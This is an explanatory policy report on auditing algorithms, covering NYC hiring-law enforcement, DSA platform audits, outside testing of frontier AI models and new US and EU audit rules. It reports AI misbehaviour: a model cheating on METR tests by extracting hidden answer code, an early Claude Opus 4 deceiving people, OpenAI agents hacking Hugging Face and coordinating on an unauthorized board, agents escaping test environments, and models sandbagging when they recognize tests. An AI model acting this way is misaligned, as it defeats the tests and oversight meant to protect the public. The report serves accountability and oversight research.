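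The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer posted the results. In June 2025 the department's commissioner had told the City Council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

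The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and get technical help with reviewing audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the ones the comptroller had identified, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law.)

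This may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The department has not publicly announced a penalty under Local Law 144.

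### The yearly audit under the Digital Services Act

The DSA avoids some of these weaknesses. The Commission decides which services need a yearly audit, so a company can't exempt itself. The audit covers most of a platform's duties under the law, including those on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors.

Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, with three main limits. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. An auditor that hopes to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

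The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The platform then has one month to write an implementation report explaining how it will carry out each recommendation, or why it refuses and what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and implementation reports, but can remove confidential material.

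An implementation report is the platform's own account of its changes, so it can't confirm a fix, though the next year's auditor can at least check that account. In a required audit outside the DSA, Guidehouse's tests led to a documented repair when Meta replaced its faulty sampling software, but Guidehouse had numerical targets to check.

DSA auditors have much vaguer instructions. The Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for any of them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied how auditors had used this freedom. They compared four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok.

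| | Can users change how the platform picks content for them? | Does the platform know which users are minors? | Does it keep sensitive data out of ad targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Said it had validated YouTube's sorting of adults and minors, but gave no method or error rate | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories |
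| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Accepted the age that users had stated | Cited contracts that assigned responsibility for the data |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence about changes during the year | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because the Commission was investigating | Checked that TikTok blocked ads containing banned keywords |

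EY used different tests for YouTube and Facebook, although both had the same legal duty. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, even though people use the two services differently.

Where KPMG lacked evidence about TikTok, it said so and reached negative conclusions. EY faced similar difficulties with YouTube and Meta but reached positive conclusions, and it sometimes disclosed less of its work. TikTok's worse results may therefore reflect a more candid auditor rather than weaker compliance.

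Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for financial records. An auditor inspects documents, interviews managers, watches or repeats a procedure, and checks that the right controls exist. This works well for a payroll system, which will probably work the same way tomorrow. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a test on one day is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the year. Checking for banned keywords also can't show whether an advertiser can use the pages people visit to target those with an illness.

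One study of the audit reports found no method in them that could assess how an algorithmic system behaves over time, and it recommends adding sock-puppet audits. To test the ban on targeting minors with personalized ads, for example, an auditor could create adult and teenage accounts with the same interests and compare the ads they receive. An auditor should not rely on the platform's own explanations. In earlier research, TikTok gave "you commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

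The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. They also study sock-puppet methods and acknowledge that this may have made them more critical. Sock puppets have weaknesses too, as the disagreements about YouTube showed, but a DSA auditor, unlike the academics who tested YouTube, could compare sock-puppet results with the platform's internal records.

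### What a negative opinion does

Platforms were still publishing their 2026 reports in early December. EU officials want Pornhub to check the age of every visitor. In its latest risk assessment, the company again refused, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

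FTI's rating and KPMG's negative conclusions about TikTok show that paying an auditor doesn't guarantee a favorable opinion. FTI's judgment was easier than most, because anyone who opens Pornhub can see whether it asks for proof of age. Auditors can be more lenient about a recommender system, because outsiders can't easily check their conclusions.

Pornhub's concern about privacy is reasonable, since age checks can require adults to hand over identity documents or a photograph of their face. But this is an argument only against age checks, and the company still has to protect minors effectively.

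An auditor can't order a change or impose a fine. Its report goes to the European Commission, which must establish any breach itself and can investigate without waiting for an audit. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Pornhub over the protection of minors in May 2025, and the site was still refusing the checks when it published its 2026 risk assessment.

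## How AI developers have treated outside testers, 2023–2026

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have largely decided for themselves who may test their models and on what terms. Anyone with an account can query a public model, but outsiders need an invitation to test one before release, and only a handful have examined a developer's internal systems and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access still depends on the developer's discretion, is often limited to black-box queries, and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

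### What each kind of access can establish

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same questions once as a conservative and once as a liberal. Different answers would reveal the fault, but matching answers wouldn't rule it out, because it may still appear with other questions and nobody can try them all. The auditor also can't tell whether a good answer came from the model itself or from a separate filter around it.

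With white-box access, the auditor can check whether any signal inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. Finding none is much stronger evidence that the model will treat both groups alike, although the tools for reading these signals are imperfect. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of that training, so the auditor can see what the model could do if someone stole it or removed its safeguards.

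Outside-the-box access can help explain the fault. For example, training records might show that the people who rated the chatbot's answers had rewarded it for agreeing with them, and the developer would then know what to change.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, because it works on any model and shows how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also have deeper access, which is compatible with this view.

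Developers worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors test models through an interface that prevents copying, or work at the developer's offices. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. The worry is still reasonable, since METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

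### Terms of service and safe harbors

To find failures, testers often reword forbidden requests until a safeguard misses one, which can look just like misuse to the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers who broke the terms could lose their accounts or be sued. Midjourney suspended one of the paper's authors, the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could produce near copies of film stills.

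Suspending a researcher's account can stop outside testing of a chatbot more completely than it would stop research on social media. A researcher banned from X may still be able to read public posts, but most leading chatbots require an account, and other people's conversations with them are private.

Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers studied milder problems to avoid trouble, or shared serious findings only with friends. Knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help applicants get into its researcher access programs. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such experiences were.

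The paper proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts for the tests (a technical safe harbor). To keep companies from favoring friendly researchers, it suggested letting universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or having companies offer a transparent appeal against suspensions.

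People could pose as researchers to get the protection of a safe harbor, which is one reason to have an outside body check them first. Even a genuine researcher could leak dangerous material that a model produced, so a safe harbor would also need rules on storing and publishing results.

Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported in 2024 that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI had expanded its legal safe harbor for security research to include some academic work on model safety, but it was unclear what the expansion covered.

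In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some of its terms of service, and to support them if someone else sues. HackerOne lists Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a customer, but its announcement does not name any AI developer that has adopted the safe harbor. No leading developer is known to have made these promises in full.

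The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But a test for racial bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research, and companies can still sue testers.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

When Buolamwini and Gebru finished Gender Shades, they had three companies to notify. A flaw in a general-purpose model may concern more companies, because it can affect every product built on the model and other developers' models may share it. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on a model that outsiders could examine in full.

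In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modeled on computer security. If a nurse found that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a children's medicine when asked in Swahili, the nurse would fill in a standard report with the model and version, what happened, how to reproduce it, and which company policy it violates. The developer would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not just security holes, through a dedicated channel and would protect the nurse from legal action. A shared coordination center would pass the report to other developers whose models might make the same mistake and help settle when to publish it. Without the center, the nurse would have to work out which other companies to contact, and each might want a different form.

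Developers have put some of this into practice. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already pay for reports of some safety flaws. A bounty program gives testers somewhere to send reports, but the company decides which flaws qualify and may require secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities. That could warn other developers, but it gives an outside tester no way to find out whether those developers received the warning. Developers are not known to have adopted a common report form or set up the proposed coordination center.

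### Testing before release

In 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release. Stanford HAI later called their record "uneven", according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. The main outside testers have been two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two private organizations, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

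Outside testers often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which cites Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. The longest assessments the paper describes took more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that went wrong, though the developer may have to delay the release or assign staff to help.

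METR (2026) had fairly broad access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some safeguards, and the model's full chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

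| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still reasonably concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but its own test could not support that conclusion alone, so it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

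METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a future model misbehaved less, METR might worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and ruling that out would require deep access to internal systems. Testers of frontier models therefore have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, might recognize a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including an unreleased version of Claude, would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. It also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use.

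### Who approves and pays for the reports

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

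METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 went through the same kind of review. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had removed from the public version, including details of an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's answers to that checklist had made it more confident in its conclusions. Readers therefore could not examine some of the evidence behind those conclusions.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' chains of thought and private information about how the company monitored them. No company could veto the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but could not make them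 very hard to shut down.

The companies could, however, remove private information about themselves, or leave the project without METR disclosing that they had left, so readers can't tell whether other companies took part and then left. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected these decisions.

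METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors and UK AISI among its funders. Developers give it free use of their models, and it depends on them for this access, but not for income in the way Guidehouse depended on Meta. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, only three had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

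### Working inside the companies

In 2026, developers let a few outsiders examine their internal systems. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. This access is much closer to white-box and outside-the-box access than a week of testing an unreleased model.

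METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. That may be enough time to reconstruct what the agents did, but finding the cause could require tracing the behavior to particular training runs. METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

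### Findings that led to changes

The clearest cases of developers fixing flaws followed tests by government institutes. In 2025, the US institute, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of that computer. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that weaknesses found by CAISI and UK AISI had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Neither institute is known to have published a retest, so the only public evidence that the repairs worked is the companies' own statements.

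Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people so often that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its May 2025 system card and said its own tests had found similar behavior, which it had largely corrected before release. Apollo's finding may therefore have influenced the release without being the main reason for the correction. Apollo is not known to have tested the final version.

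Another outside review changed how OpenAI tested a model before release. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, and that the company could not take back if it proved dangerous. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous someone else could make it. METR (2025) reviewed these experiments and made 17 recommendations. In the model card, OpenAI listed separately the outside recommendations it had implemented and those it had not adopted, so readers can see where the company disagreed with its reviewers. They can't see this when a company says only that it consulted experts.

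### A criticism that Anthropic did not resolve

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how Anthropic staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

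METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic therefore had little reason to withdraw the model. METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the evidence inadequate.

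## Audit rules for frontier AI developers, 2025–2026

METR, Apollo and the government institutes tested frontier models because developers agreed to let them. New rules in Europe and the United States put more pressure on developers to agree, but most do not require an audit. An EU code of practice calls for outside evaluation, California and New York require companies to disclose how they manage risks, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Only the DSA requires an audit, and it covers the ChatGPT service, not every model OpenAI builds.

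### The EU code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms on a very large scale. It does not require them to use outsiders. An early draft of the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, called for tests by the EU's AI Office and third parties before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that this went beyond the Act. The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) kept the outside evaluators but added two exemptions. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

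Developers don't have to follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the code, a developer chooses its own evaluators and must explain the choice to the AI Office. It must give the evaluators "adequate" access, which can include signals inside the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, far longer than UK AISI and Apollo had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to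 pass the same test.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on simple tests of ability, and the developer must know of nothing else that makes it riskier. This exemption mostly helps with smaller models, since a new flagship normally scores higher than the last one.

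The other exemption applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this as a case where evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts". The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can do this work, so developers may often qualify for this exemption.

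After release, the developer must give free access to some independent evaluators, chosen using published criteria. It may not sue them or suspend their accounts for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than the partial safe harbors developers had offered voluntarily, but they appear to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted.

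If an evaluator finds that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and advises against releasing it, the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. If it releases the model anyway, it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision. It must also send the evaluator's report, if confidentiality agreements allow, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

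### The Commission's powers and its reported plan to use them

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers, get access to their models and order recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer in the invented case could ignore its evaluator, but it would risk a fine if it ignored the Commission.

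Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Commission is not known to have opened either investigation yet.

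The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a model that causes harm before its release. But the code requires signatories to report cyberattacks as serious incidents within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Commission could check whether the companies met that deadline.

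### ChatGPT as a search engine

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. The heaviest duties, including the yearly audit and data access for researchers, start four months after a company receives notice, so OpenAI's begin in December.

If regulators start approving requests for internal data, researchers could learn how often real users ask ChatGPT about suicide and what it tells them.

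The DSA audit has a narrower scope than the AI Act. It concerns a service that people in the EU use, so it wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff or sells to other companies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When it releases a model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could report that it had used none and still comply. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits.

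Outside testers can still help enforce SB 53. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a tester showed that a developer had skipped a safety test it had promised in its framework, California's attorney general could use the evidence in court. But a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

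New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* compared the risks that different rules cover and found that neither state law includes emotional dependence on AI or AI's role in self-harm, which are among the harms people most often associate with chatbots. The EU code partly covers them.

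### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
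- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced several on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring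 an auditor by signing a contract.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

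The effect of the audits depends largely on whether the board committee acts on what auditors tell it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. An auditor who raised the same concerns could also be ignored, and the accord has no penalty for that.

Two people in the audit business have criticized the accord for not setting standards for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then audit them. An auditor also asks for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. The dispute over HireVue's audit showed that their complaint is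 sound, though both have a commercial interest, since accreditation rules would favor established firms like theirs.

The federal government also has a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but the White House decided not to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only a select group of companies know the details, so outsiders can't use the framework to judge the auditors' work.

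### The rules compared

| | EU code and AI Act | DSA, for ChatGPT | SB 53 and RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Developer chooses; code does not specify who pays | OpenAI | No audit required | Developer hires; payment terms not specified |
| What the auditor may see | "Adequate" access, including the model's inner workings where appropriate | Data and premises needed for the audit | No right of access | Not specified |
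| What is measured | At least four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Compliance with the DSA | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own methods | Whether the developer's controls work |
| What is published | A summary, if needed; the AI Office gets the full report | Audit report and OpenAI's response, without confidential parts | Developer's framework and a report on each new model | No publication duty announced |
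| What happens when a finding is ignored | Developer explains its decision to the AI Office; the Commission can restrict the model or fine the developer up to 3% of turnover | OpenAI must justify its refusal; the Commission can investigate and fine it up to 6% of turnover | No duty to act on an auditor's finding, but penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Board committee should ensure a repair; no penalty |

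Only the EU rules combine outside evaluation with a regulator that can act on the results. The accord would cover Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, but it does not specify anything that Meta's auditor has a right to see.

### A proposal for stronger audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and more than 40 co-authors proposed a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some co-authors work for organizations that test models, such as METR and Apollo, or for companies that could profit from audits, such as the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions. They therefore have a stake in the proposal too, though the group is unusually frank about the limits of each kind of audit.

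Its main idea is that an audit should state how much confidence it can support. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, with cost estimates that the authors call very uncertain:

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, chain of thought, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems; policies that staff don't follow |
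| 2 | Months or longer | Some inner workings, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Any model, system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

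Suppose a company claims that, before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks. At level 1, an auditor would run its own tests for a few weeks and mostly trust the company's account of everything else. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, read the release records and ask staff whether anyone had overruled a warning. A level 3 auditor would also check the company's computing records for signs of a more dangerous model that it had not mentioned. A level 4 auditor would assume that the company might falsify those records. This level is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

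Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 audits could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if investment began soon.

Letting companies choose and pay their auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries. Financial auditors who relied on a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. To reduce this risk, the proposal calls for limits on how much an auditor earns from one client, a public body that can revoke an auditor's credentials, and research on other ways to pay auditors. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

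### The case against requiring audits

The cost is a modest obstacle for the companies that signed the accord, but a more serious one for smaller developers. People with the right skills are also scarce. Many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies they would audit, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Auditors could also face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, which might lead them to avoid the most dangerous models.

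Mandatory audits also need criteria, but none are generally accepted for frontier AI, and existing laws contain few detailed safety standards. An auditor might be able to check only whether the company follows its own policies, which could be weak. Developers can tune their models to a detailed test set by regulators, and the test may be out of date within months. But if regulators leave the method open, companies can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of AI they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defense.

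Each additional person with deep access increases the risk of leaks. A stolen model can run without its developer's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. One system designed to reduce these risks protects both the model and the auditor's questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it, but only on a small scale and not with a model in public use.

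The most worrying objection is that a weak audit could make people trust a dangerous system. The public tends to expect an audit to rule out fraud, even when the auditor has promised only to look for obvious errors. Regulators can make the same mistake. Before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which *Frontier AI Auditing* cites as a warning, they left too much of the safety checking to the manufacturer. A law that protected developers from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would leave the public worse off than having no audit.

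These are good reasons not to require the higher levels yet, but weaker reasons to reject a short, clearly limited audit of the kind METR has already carried out. Voluntary audits can also give false comfort, because companies can advertise audits they designed themselves.

### How frontier AI differs from platforms

A platform's algorithm usually affects people outside the company, who can notice a problem and test for it. But an AI developer may use its most capable model only internally, for example to write code or do research, so outsiders cannot query it. An audit of the public chatbot could then be reassuring without covering that model. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., may put little effort into public products.

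An auditor can look for an undisclosed model by comparing a company's computing records with the training runs it has reported. If the records show a month of heavy use that can't be matched to a known model, the company has to account for it. SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risk from that use. The accord covers training as well as public use, but gives auditors no stated right to see the computing records.

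Findings are also harder to publish. Sweeney could list the names she searched, so anyone could repeat the searches. An auditor who finds that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon can't publish them, and in some fields even the test questions are dangerous. Other researchers then can't check the finding or confirm a repair. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor has certified as fair. A second team with the same access could repeat the test, but this would be weaker public confirmation than the Gender Shades re-audit, since readers would have to trust both teams.

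A frontier model may learn to recognize a safety test without its developer intending it, whereas carmakers had to program their software to recognize an emissions test. The model may then deliberately perform badly, which researchers call "sandbagging", or behave better than usual. An audit could therefore be misleading even if an honest developer gives the auditor full access. The EU code requires evaluators to use methods that reduce this risk, and auditors with access to the model's inner workings have more ways to look for such behavior. These methods can't yet guarantee that a model has shown everything it can do.

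Even an accurate audit result may soon be out of date. Platforms also change their algorithms often, but an AI developer can make a model much more dangerous without retraining it, such as by connecting it to the internet or relaxing a filter. If an auditor tests a model without outside tools in March and the developer adds them in April, the March result is weak evidence about the product people are using. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the company released. Under the EU code, a developer must generally update its report on its most capable models every six months, and must repeat its risk assessment before releasing a change that seriously undermines the previous assessment. The developer first judges whether a change is that serious.
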